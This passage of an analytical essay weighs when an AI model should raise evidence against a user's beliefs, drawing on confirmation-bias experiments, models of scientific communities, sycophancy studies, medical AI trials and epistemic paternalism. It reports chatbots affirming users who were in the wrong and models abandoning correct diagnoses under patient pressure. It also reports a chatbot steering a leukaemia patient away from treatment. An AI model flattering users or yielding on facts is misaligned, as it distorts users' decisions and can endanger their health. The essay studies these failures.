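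The rule also depends on the assistant's estimate of $q$, which confirmation bias or a user's stored profile could distort. If the assistant judges the evidence correctly, the supplement user has an 83% chance of being wrong and the coffee user a 6% chance, according to the earlier ten-study calculations, so the assistant should challenge only the supplement user in the starting example.

However, the rule counts only whether people change their minds, and a good answer can also leave them with the right level of confidence. The way the assistant presents the evidence can also change the break-even point. Suppose it reports all the studies in proportion, and this still corrects a quarter of the users who are wrong but unsettles only one in a hundred of those who are right. The break-even point then falls from 23% to 12%. If the assistant could do this in one sentence, with a time cost of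 0.05, the break-even point would be about 6%, and even the coffee user would be a borderline case. But a single sentence probably wouldn't correct as many people.

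## Testing hypotheses in research

New scientific ideas usually start out vague and partly wrong, so an assistant can nearly always find something against them, including those that later turn out to be right. Researchers need contrary evidence at some point, but they may not need it equally at every stage.

### Discovering the laws of an artificial universe

In the 1970s, a group at Bowling Green State University built computer simulations that were closer to real research than Wason's number task. *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney, 1977) describes one in which people formed hypotheses about the laws of a small artificial world and then chose where to investigate next. They tended to go where they would probably see their hypothesis confirmed rather than where they could test alternatives. But when they came across evidence that plainly refuted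 a wrong hypothesis, they rejected the hypothesis. This is promising for an assistant that finds contrary evidence, although these people had much less at stake than a scientist defending years of work.

The group's next experiment, in 1978, was less encouraging. Participants fired particles across nine screens containing 27 objects, most of which had invisible boundaries that deflected the particles. Half of the participants were taught extensively about the value of falsification, yet most participants still tried to confirm their hypotheses. The few who readily gave up a hypothesis after a contrary result ended further from the laws governing the particles' motion than they had started.

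In *When Falsification Fails*, Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt gave 20 science undergraduates two hours to work on a harder version. Ten first learned to think of several hypotheses and try to disprove each one, while the other ten got no such advice.

| Average score | No advice | Told to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation of the laws (out of 25) | 9.25 | 3.35 |
| Judging whether particle paths were correct (out of 15) | 9.85 | 6.50 |
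| Multiple-choice test | 15.85 | 12.00 |

The overall difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), but with ten people in each group, a few able students could have accounted for much of it. The advice also combined looking for refutations with considering several hypotheses at once, so we can't tell which did the harm.

One student's mistake suggests how the harm might arise. He correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle, and tried to disprove this by firing a particle through the rectangle from close by. After two more shots, he dropped the idea. But the invisible field around the rectangle didn't affect particles that started inside it, so his first shot would have looked the same whether or not the field existed. He treated a result with a likelihood ratio of about 1 as a refutation, because his hypothesis was still too vague for him to know what it predicted.

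Contrary results can also be wrong. Gorman (1994), in *Cognitive Psychology of Science*, describes a version of the number task in which the experimenter warned people that some of the answers might be false. When all the answers were true, 79% of people found the rule. When a fifth were false, only 13% did, even though people repeated their tests to check for errors.

### Confirming early and disconfirming late

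Ryan Tweney, one of the Bowling Green psychologists, concluded that people should look for evidence for their hypothesis early in an inquiry and evidence against it later. "Early" means while they still know little about the problem, however long they have worked on it. At that stage they need some regularity to build on, and even a partly wrong hypothesis helps them decide where to look.

Kevin Dunbar's experiments on a simulated genetics problem fit this advice. People learned that some genes switch others on, then had to explain results caused by genes switching others off. According to Gorman, seven of them made it their goal to explain the surprising results, and five of those seven found the right mechanism. Others kept looking for a gene that switched others on, or reinterpreted that idea to fit the results. In a second experiment, Dunbar added a gene that did switch another on. This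 made it easier for people to discover that genes were also switching others off, perhaps because they had found what they were looking for and could turn to what remained unexplained.

Garavan and colleagues tried to test the advice directly by giving half of their students a large map of the artificial universe, showing the results of 25 earlier experiments. The map was meant to start them at a late stage of research. It made no measurable difference, apparently because most of them stopped looking at it once they were absorbed in their own experiments, even though a glance would have refuted some of their hypotheses. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about when to disconfirm, but it suggests that contrary evidence may have no effect if an assistant only displays it beside the researcher's work.

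Telling people to try to falsify their hypotheses does sometimes help. *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984) notes that the first success involved people working in groups. Gorman then found that the instructions helped individuals with Wason's rule if they couldn't ask the experimenter whether their guesses were right. The instructions stopped helping with an even broader rule, that the three numbers must be different. People tried to find triplets that broke this rule but didn't know where to look. An assistant that knows the literature might be able to tell researchers where to look for evidence against their hypotheses.

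The case for seeking confirmation early is plausible, but it rests on small studies in which each test took almost no time or effort. Garavan's students each ran 120 experiments on average. A biologist might spend a year on a conjecture that somebody refuted a decade ago, and would much rather hear about it in the first week. The studies are evidence against making refutation the researcher's main goal at the start, or treating the first contrary result as decisive. They don't show that researchers are better off not knowing what others have found.

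### Why a community might want stubborn members

Stubbornness might help science even if it is bad for an individual scientist. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. He thought this was reasonable as long as the changes led to new predictions that sometimes succeeded. If members only explained away failures, he considered the programme to be degenerating. Gorman gives the example of the physicist Walter Kaufmann, whose experiments seemed to refute special relativity. Einstein was not persuaded and wanted someone to repeat them, and Kaufmann's result later turned out to be wrong.

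Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, considered how a community should divide its labour. Suppose ten laboratories want to find the cause of a disease. (The numbers are invented.) Everyone agrees that there is a 70% chance that the cause is a toxin and a 30% chance that it is a virus. A laboratory working on the right cause has a 30% chance of proving it within five years, independently of the others. If all ten study the toxin, the chance that at least one succeeds is

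$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.7^{10}) \approx 68\%$$

If four of the ten laboratories study the virus instead, the chance of success is 85%, the highest possible. Laboratories that just work on the most likely cause will never reach this split, but those that want to be first might come close. If all ten study the toxin, each has a 6.8% chance of winning the race, but one that switches to the virus has a 9% chance. A second laboratory also gains by switching, but a third doesn't. With two on the virus, the community has an 81% chance of success. Results like this are behind Kitcher's conclusion, summarized in the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), that scientists who seek fame may serve science better than those who seek only the truth.

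The laboratories in this example don't have to be biased, since they can agree that the virus is the less likely cause and still study it. An assistant therefore does no harm just by giving every laboratory the same accurate summary, but it would do harm by advising them all to stop studying the virus.

In Kevin Zollman's models, early evidence can mislead a whole group. In one example, doctors choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each doctor uses whichever looks better so far and sees the results of the doctors they are in contact with. If the better treatment has a run of bad luck and everyone hears about it, they may all stop using it. They then collect no more data on it and never discover their mistake. Groups whose members communicate less, or start with stronger opinions, keep trying both treatments for longer and settle on the better one more often. Zollman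 calls this transient diversity, because the disagreement has to end eventually for the group to settle on a treatment. If the doctors have few contacts and also start with very strong opinions, the disagreement can last forever.

*Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) applies a model of this type to confirmation bias. In one version, a person accepts someone else's result with probability $\lambda^t$, where $\lambda$ is how likely they thought the result was and $t$ measures their bias. Someone who gave a result a 5% chance accepts it 5% of the time if $t = 1$, 22% of the time if $t = 0.5$, and always if $t = 0$. Groups with more of this bias agreed on the better option more often but took longer, sometimes much longer. When the problem was easy, the bias made little difference because nearly every group solved it.

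In another version, people ignored any result that seemed too unlikely to them. Groups then split into camps that never agreed, and when this bias was strong, fewer people ended up with the right answer. The first version differed in that people still occasionally took contrary results into account.

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that researchers who are determined to reach a particular conclusion can make science as a whole more reliable, even if they reason worse themselves. The main reply is that, in the models, the group benefits only because someone else keeps collecting contrary results and the stubborn members sometimes accept them. The simulated researchers also share all their results honestly. An assistant that gives confirming responses could undermine both conditions, because its users would see fewer contrary results and cite fewer of them in their own papers. Similarly,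 in a talk at the London School of Economics, Zollman presented a model in which biased communities outperform unbiased ones but can perform abysmally after small changes in who communicates with whom.

### When everyone uses the same assistant

A popular assistant could make a scientific community resemble Zollman's best-connected groups. If it ranks one early study as the strongest objection to an idea, it may show that study to every researcher who asks about the idea, whereas a single stubborn colleague would not reach them all. The researchers may then all abandon the idea within the same month.

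Researchers who rely on the same assistant would also share its mistakes. Suppose five colleagues read a draft, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they read independently, the chance that they all miss it is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. If they all rely instead on one assistant that has a 70% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that everyone misses it rises to 30%, even though the assistant is a better critic than any of them. It would be best to use both, with the colleagues reading the draft before they see what the assistant found.

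An assistant that tells each researcher they are right creates the opposite problem, because it leaves researchers as divided as they were before. One reader defended such assistants in a comment under an opinion piece on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. The reader argued that biases can be useful to society as long as they are personal, and that AI systems that reinforce them will do no harm if people start out with different beliefs and can learn from feedback. The models show why the second condition, learning from feedback, is difficult to meet.

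An assistant could avoid both problems by separating what the evidence shows from what is worth studying. It might tell the seventh laboratory working on the toxin that the toxin is still the more likely cause, but that hardly anyone is studying the virus. The assistant would need to know what other groups are studying, and it often won't.

### Tests of AI critique at work

There is little evidence from actual AI tools. In *It makes you think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues studied "provocations", short critiques that appear beside an AI's suggestions. They asked 24 people to use an AI tool to shortlist either charities for grants or bad films for a family movie night. The tool suggested criteria, such as a film's box office takings. For half the participants, each criterion came with a provocation pointing out a limitation or an alternative.

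People made thoughtful remarks in response. One realized, for example, that box office takings measure a film's popularity and not its quality. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how varied their shortlists were, how often they reflected aloud, how many changes they made or how reflective they said they had been. On three of the 30 individual questions about reflection, the group with provocations reported significantly less of it. They were less likely, for instance, to say they had considered that the AI could be wrong (3.08 against 4.08 on a five-point scale). With so many questions, one or two such differences could easily be due to chance, but people may also have relied on the provocations instead of questioning the AI themselves.

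With 12 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only very large effects, of around 1.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.26, the average benefit of training against cognitive biases, would take about 230 people per group. Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that they probably had too few participants and inadequate measures, and they rely mainly on what people said. Those comments are useful for learning how people experience provocations (one participant, for example, was used to ignoring "fluff" in warnings), but they can't show that provocations improve decisions. The provocations were also critiques of the AI's suggestions, and people may find these easier to accept than critiques of their own hypotheses.

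Critiques might work better if they draw on knowledge of the subject. Von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, reflect on two tools they helped build. One discusses paintings, and might ask whether a user's interpretation changes once they know the artist was working during a revolution. The other helps developers find privacy risks in AI products. Both ask people for their own thoughts before offering more help. Some participants found the questions engaging, while others were frustrated that the system seemed to have the answer but wouldn't give it. Experts sometimes found the questions condescending, and beginners sometimes deferred too much to the tools.

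Von Davier and colleagues think that generic questions such as "Why?" would have achieved less, but call this speculation. The tests involved 13 people for the art tool and 12 for each version of the privacy tool, and did not compare specific questions with generic ones.

The most useful tools for scientists would probably be assistants that retrieve contradicting papers or design tests their hypothesis could fail, but nobody seems to have randomly given such tools to some researchers yet and checked whether their conclusions held up better. In the Scholarly Kitchen piece, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, who both work in the publishing industry, warn that an AI agent can search using the researcher's own framing and overlook papers that use unfamiliar terms. They recommend asking a question before revealing which answer you favour, and asking for criticism in a new conversation so that the AI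 doesn't start from its earlier reasoning. This advice is sensible, but they don't test it. The language models in the number task mostly proposed triplets that fit their own guesses, so they may also need help designing a test that a hypothesis could fail.

### Preparing people for debate

*Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) proposes using the assistant before a group discussion and leaving the judgement to the group. The proposal is based on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others say. On this view, confirmation bias divides the work efficiently, because each person builds the best case for their own side and the others look for its flaws.

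Under the proposal, people first come up with ideas alone, so that the assistant doesn't push them all towards the same ones. The assistant then helps them strengthen their arguments, with a little affirmation to keep them invested. Finally, it raises likely objections so that they can prepare for them, without saying who is right.

This approach suits a laboratory meeting where people disagree and all want the truth. De Jong and colleagues recognize that it would work badly in a group that already agrees, because nobody would look for the flaws. The second step is also risky if the meeting never happens, since the researcher is left with a more persuasive version of an untested idea. And if everyone rehearses with the same assistant, they may all miss the same objections. The paper sets out a position and reports no experiment, so we don't know whether the final debate would make up for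 the extra confidence.

### One researcher at two stages

In an invented example, a plant scientist notices that wheat plots treated with a soil fungus did better one dry summer, and suspects that the fungus helps wheat survive drought. Two published experiments found a benefit and four found none, but three of those four used well-watered plants. Two years later, the scientist has run three successful field trials and is about to submit a paper. Another group has since reported that dead fungus works just as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from nutrients in the material the fungus grows in.

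| Response | Early conjecture | About to submit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Encourages the scientist, but hides the fact that most experiments found nothing | Improves the wording and leaves the reviewers to find the rival explanation |
| Answer plus caveat | Mentions the four null results, and helps if it adds that three used well-watered plants | Mentions the dead fungus, though a busy author may skip it |
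| Representative | Shows that hardly anyone has tested the fungus in dry soil | Shows how the trials fit with everything else, including the dead fungus |
| Challenge-first | Opens with the strongest null result, which may end a promising idea | Opens with the dead fungus while there is still time to test it |
| Question-asking | Asks when the fungus should help and when it shouldn't, which makes the idea testable | Asks what a sceptical reviewer would say, but the scientist may not know about the dead fungus |

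At the early stage, an assistant should probably ask what the conjecture predicts, then give a representative summary of the evidence. The three experiments on well-watered plants would probably have found nothing even if the fungus helps in a drought, so they are almost no evidence against the conjecture. A scientist who has not yet worked out that the fungus should matter only in dry soil might take them as a refutation, and an assistant that opened with them would encourage that mistake. The case for a blunter warning is much stronger if the scientist is about to apply for three years of funding.

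Challenge-first looks best before submission under the decision rule for challenges. The hypothesis is now precise enough for a contrary result to count against it, and the scientist knows enough to reject a bad objection. An assistant is therefore less likely to unsettle someone who is right, and correcting someone who is wrong is worth more because other people may build on the paper. The scientist is also more committed and may look for reasons to dismiss the other group's result, so the assistant could suggest a test along with the objection, such as growing wheat in dry soil with live fungus, dead fungus and none. If the live and dead fungus work equally well, the scientist will have to explain a result from their own greenhouse, not just one from another group.

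## Advice on personal, medical and political questions

Someone who doubts an objection to their side of a family dispute usually can't test it, as a scientist could by running another experiment. Suppose a user refused to lend their sister money, hasn't heard from her since, and asks an assistant how to deal with someone so unreasonable. The best evidence against the user's view is probably the sister's account, perhaps that the user had once promised to help. The assistant has heard only one side, so it can't give a representative answer. To challenge the user, it has to either guess what the sister would say or ask the user about her side.

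The hypothesis is also partly about the user's own conduct, so accepting an objection may mean owing someone an apology. Only some of it is factual. Whether the user made a promise is a factual question, but two siblings can agree on every fact and still disagree about what they owe each other. No evidence can disconfirm a claim that is purely about values, so the assistant can offer only arguments against it. The user may not want those either if they have already decided to call their sister and want sympathy first.

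### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people, using 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum's readers, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

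The 49% appears to be an average of three results (48% for the requests for advice, 51% for the Reddit posts and 47% for the harmful actions), which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The Reddit result is also hard to interpret because readers had condemned the writer of every post in the set, so a model that disagreed with readers at random would look sycophantic too. The tests ended in August 2025, so the models are now old.

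Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested what this does to users. In the first two, people imagined themselves in the place of someone Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the affirming version changed people's ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the disapproving one.

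| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. When people wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Neither a warmer tone nor the label affected these judgements.

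The affirming chatbot in the third experiment approved of users about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment roughly compares an ordinary assistant with one that challenges everybody. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the comparison chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Its disapproval at least matched what most readers thought in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones, and the chatbot condemned people who had behaved well along with those who hadn't. A fall in users' conviction shows that the chatbot was persuasive, but not how often it was right.

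Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as agreement. The gap could therefore come from the affirming chatbot making people surer, the disapproving one making them less sure, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming and neutral chatbots in a 1,099-person study of conflicts. After one conversation, the affirming chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, but this suggests that the disapproving chatbot may account for much of the gap.

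A milder default might still help. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. An assistant could ask the user what their sister would say about the loan, which would bring in her side without judging who is right.

### Three weeks of agreement

Friends can supply some of what the assistant leaves out, and they may know the sister. A three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether an affirming chatbot interferes with this. Its 1,364 participants mostly discussed plans or habits of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, those with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, but the affirming chatbot seems to have changed how they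 compared those people with the chatbot. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the affirming chatbot, the difference was 0.13 points.

The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. But a separate experiment with 592 people had consistent results. After one conversation with an affirming chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. People who feel this way may never discuss the problem with a friend who would disagree.

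Most people preferred the affirming chatbot because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, although this is not what people say they want from an AI. When 228 people rated the kinds of support they would look for, they valued sympathy and reassurance much more from people close to them than from an AI, but valued information about equally from both. Another 391 people talked to either an affirming or a neutral chatbot, and rated the affirming one higher for sympathy and reassurance but no higher for information. Removing the affirmation would therefore take away something people enjoy without making the advice seem more informative. However, the affirming chatbot did not improve people's emotional well-being over the three weeks compared with the neutral or challenging one, so they may not lose much without it.

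### Arguing with a moral judgement

Counterarguments can change people's minds even on questions that facts can't settle. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 56 younger and 74 older people in Japan two well-known dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People rated the act from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing five arguments for the opposite view, read the arguments aloud and rated the act again.

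About 32% of participants changed their minds on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. Older people did so more often than younger people (39% against 23% on the switch, and 41% against 32% on the footbridge), but the overall difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). Among the older people, those who changed their minds about the footbridge scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change their minds, but trust in AI didn't predict who would.

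The study had no control group that rated the dilemmas twice without reading counterarguments, so some of the switching may be ordinary wavering between 3 and 4 on the scale. An experimenter also sat with each person and reminded them of their first answer before showing them the case against it, which may have put some pressure on them. Even so, a third of people switching is a lot for a question with no agreed answer.

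The chatbot argued against whatever the person had said, so its influence didn't favour either view. If people on both sides were equally likely to change their minds, approval of pulling the switch would fall from 65% to 55%, and approval of pushing the man would rise from 27% to 44%. An assistant that always challenged its users' values would push opinion on every moral question towards an even split, whatever the merits of the two sides. On questions of fact, an assistant can avoid this by reporting the balance of the evidence, but moral questions have no such balance to report.

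### A self-diagnosis

A user has a painful, swollen calf after a long flight and tells an assistant that they have pulled a muscle. The evidence against this is that a blood clot can cause the same symptoms and that long flights make clots more likely. The user can still act on this evidence by seeing a doctor today.

If a user thinks their sore calf is only strained, an objection could catch a clot or cause an unnecessary trip to the doctor. Say that catching a clot is a gain of 100 and an unnecessary trip is a loss of 2. Under the decision rule for challenges, with the probabilities and time cost from the starting example, the assistant should speak up when there is more than about a 1% chance that the user is wrong. If the user instead suspects a clot and is about to go to hospital, an assistant that always looks for contrary evidence would point out that most sore calves are only strained.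 That objection could save an unnecessary trip, a gain of 2, or leave a clot untreated, a loss of 100, so the assistant should be about 95% sure that the user is wrong before raising it. A default for medical questions therefore has to depend on whether an objection would send the user towards care or away from it.

Fear of a serious illness can also keep people from treatment. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) describe an elderly man with leukaemia. A chatbot had convinced him that he had a rare complication, and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and they disagreed with the chatbot, but the man still refused the treatment. By the time he agreed to it, it was too late to save him.

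An assistant can object at the right moment only if it keeps its own view when the user disagrees. Manoranjan and colleagues had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases while a simulated patient insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis, without reporting any new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, the models adopted it 32% of the time on average. Two current free models did better, with Claude Sonnet 5 adopting it 11% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 16%. But Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, usually to one the patient hadn't suggested. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since many of the cases were hard. It is still worrying that a patient who expressed only mild doubt and suggested no alternative changed the models' diagnoses more often than most of the patients who named one.

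People are at least as easy to sway. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to choose among three diagnoses for a described patient, then played them a scripted AI recommendation of two or three plausible sentences. When it contradicted their choice, they changed their answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so we don't know whether people ended up closer to the truth. People may also be more stubborn about their own symptoms than about a stranger's, but laypeople have little to check a diagnosis against.

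Doctors react differently from patients. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. This weakens the case for a default that waits for the user to state a belief before showing evidence against it. It also suggests that professionals may ignore good objections while patients accept bad ones.

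The best controlled evidence on AI that checks a diagnosis comes from 16 clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to read their notes in the background and flag likely errors. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool. It reports that AI Consult marks its responses green, yellow or red and interrupts only when it detects a problem. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had caught a child's condition she would otherwise have missed.

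Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the clinician had used the tool. The tool did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Failures were so rare that even a trial with more than 9,000 patients could easily miss a modest benefit.

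The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the alerts and ignored nearly a quarter. The difficulty seems to lie more in persuading clinicians than in finding their mistakes. The tool is still a good model for an assistant because it doesn't interrupt most decisions and adds no noticeable time to a visit (the median was 11 minutes in both groups).

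AI Consult flags errors in general, but trials of a simple prompt to consider other diagnoses are harder to find. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* proposes such prompts as a safeguard but doesn't test them. The closest evidence is on AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, these lists helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. When the AI's output was biased, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse.

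An assistant that raises an objection should also suggest what to do next. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some physicians saw only which treatments to avoid, and many said they would rather know what to do. For the user with the swollen calf, "it might not be a muscle" is much less useful than "a clot can look like this, so have someone examine it today".

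### A political claim

A user might oppose a higher minimum wage in their city because they believe it would eliminate many jobs. An assistant could show them studies of similar increases that found few job losses. If a vote is coming, the studies could inform the user's choice, but one person's vote rarely decides the outcome, so the stakes for the user are much lower than with a blood clot. Showing the studies is unlikely to be unkind, but it can be useless if the user also thinks governments shouldn't set wages, because they would then oppose the increase even if it eliminated no jobs.

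On a question like this, challenge-first shows people different evidence depending on which side they take. Suppose the user's neighbour supports the increase and asks the same assistant about it. The user would first see the studies that found few losses, and the neighbour would first see those that found many. If neither reads much further, each could adopt the other's original view, and they would still disagree as much as before. A representative answer would give both of them the same summary. Each could also check that the other had received it, which might reduce the suspicion of political bias that makes people resist a chatbot.

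The assistant can treat the user's factual beliefs and values separately. It has good reason to mention, unasked, that studies disagree about job losses, since the user's argument depends on that question. It has much less reason to volunteer arguments about the proper role of government. The trolley experiment suggests that these could well change the user's mind, but nobody could check whether the change was an improvement. The political chatbot experiments don't settle this, because they measured how extreme people's views were, not whether their factual beliefs or their values had changed.

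### A decision that can't be undone

A month ago, a user agreed with the doctors to withdraw their father's life support, and now tells the assistant that he would never have recovered. The assistant knows of a study in which a few patients in a similar condition recovered.

That study is evidence against the user's hypothesis, but the user can do nothing with it. Good's theorem gives no reason to mention it, because the user has no decision left to improve, and the theorem doesn't cover evidence that causes pain. In the decision rule, the gain from correcting the user is zero, so any harm or reading time outweighs it. The assistant should therefore stay silent, even if it is certain that the user is wrong.

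The same user might instead believe that they killed their father by giving up too soon. Contrary evidence, if true, would then be the kindest thing the assistant could offer. It could say that the doctors expected no recovery, and that people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A rule against raising contrary evidence with grieving people would also prevent this. Sympathy alone might even do harm, if the assistant affirmed the user's feelings so warmly that it seemed to agree they were to blame.

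Some choices can stay open after a death. The father may have had an inherited condition that the user's children should be tested for, or the user may be about to make the same decision for their mother. The study might then matter a great deal, and the assistant could raise it as information about the mother without reopening the decision about the father. None of the experiments here involved grief, so we can only guess how people would react. If the user asks directly whether he could have recovered, the assistant shouldn't say that it was impossible. It can say that a few patients do recover, that the doctors couldn't have known whether he would be one of them, and that the user decided based on what they knew then.

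## User autonomy and unrequested correction

Users can usually still act on contrary evidence when they receive it. The supplement user would probably be better off knowing about the seven trials that found no effect, but they could still complain that they never asked. This complaint is about who directs the inquiry, so it can be valid even if the user feels no reactance, and reactance alone doesn't make it valid.

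The complaint becomes an argument against the default if we accept four premises:

1. People have a claim to direct their own inquiry.
2. Contrary evidence that they didn't request interferes with that inquiry.
3. Interference without consent needs a strong justification.
4. Better beliefs alone don't provide one.

Anyone who accepts all four should conclude that an assistant must not volunteer contrary evidence merely to improve users' beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of interference epistemic paternalism. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends it in the book *Epistemic Paternalism*, and Bullock criticizes it in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*. Both define it as interfering with people's freedom to inquire however they see fit, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs or understanding.

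### The claim to direct one's own inquiry

Some philosophers use "epistemic autonomy" to mean the ideal of relying on nobody else for knowledge. Bullock agrees with the usual criticism that this ideal is neither achievable nor attractive, and people who consult an AI assistant aren't following it. The first premise requires only what Bullock calls personal sovereignty, a say over whether other people may interfere. Someone can rely on experts for nearly everything they know and still have that say.

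Ahlstrom-Vij's case for interfering begins with overconfidence. We know that people are prone to bias, but we overestimate our own reasoning, so each of us sees why others should take intellectual advice but not why we should. If that is right, an assistant that criticizes only when asked will miss many of the users who need it most. Overconfidence is a good reason to doubt that people direct their inquiries well, but they can still be entitled to direct them, just as an adult with terrible taste in books is entitled to choose what to read.

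The claim is strongest for decisions that mainly affect the person making them. A parent researching a medicine for a child is deciding for someone else, so they can't dismiss contrary evidence on the grounds that only they bear the risk.

### Withholding, adding, ordering and pressing

The second premise is harder to assess because an assistant can influence an inquiry in several ways. The philosopher Alvin Goldman started the modern debate with a 1991 paper, "Epistemic Paternalism", which was mostly about withholding evidence. His main example, as Pritchard recounts in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (2013), is the American courtroom, where rules of evidence keep some facts from jurors who might misjudge them. Goldman described this as protecting jurors from their own "folly", and thought such practices could be legitimate.

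Withholding evidence from jurors interferes with their inquiry, since they can't consider what they never hear. But the judge removes evidence, whereas showing users evidence against their hypotheses by default adds it. Of the five responses, the confirming one is closest to what the judge does, because it narrows what the user sees. It isn't paternalistic, since nobody omits the seven trials to improve the user's beliefs. Still, respect for people's inquiries is an odd reason to prefer it, unless the user wanted the evidence narrowed.

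Adding information can also be interference. Bullock gives the example of telling patients about a medical condition they would rather not know about, and Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, mentions giving away the plot of a film. In these cases the person doesn't want the information, may have said so, and can't unlearn it. A default applies only to users who haven't stated a preference.

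Jackson also worries that a broad definition would make it paternalistic to write a philosophy book that changes a student's mind. Fabien Medvecky goes further in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a collection introduced by Bernal and Axtell (2020), arguing that people constantly influence what others know, and need to, so we shouldn't treat every such influence as suspect. A user can skip or reject a sentence about seven trials, or look elsewhere. It seems reasonable to call the sentence interference only if the user has declined to hear it, or if it crowds out the help they asked for.

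Even John Stuart Mill, a famous opponent of paternalism, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law could make sellers label poisons, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that a product is poisonous. This slightly overstates the case, since Bullock mentions smokers who want to live like rock stars and would prefer not to see the warnings on the packet. But most buyers do want to know, and an assistant's users, unlike smokers, can tell it to stop showing them evidence against their hypotheses.

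The order of the evidence raises a different problem, because something has to come first. Jackson compares this with a cafeteria, which has to put some food at eye level and might as well choose the healthy food. On this view, an assistant can't be at fault merely because its ordering influences people. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, observes that everyone suspects such nudges offend against autonomy but that it is hard to say why. With challenge-first, part of the reason may be that the assistant chooses the order to work against what this particular user believes. An answer that opened with the split of three to seven would not do this, because it would open the same way for a believer and a sceptic.

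Whether users know about the policy also matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a list of values for training AI models, under which presenting counterevidence is a legitimate way to influence people, but undisclosed nudging towards a conclusion violates their autonomy.

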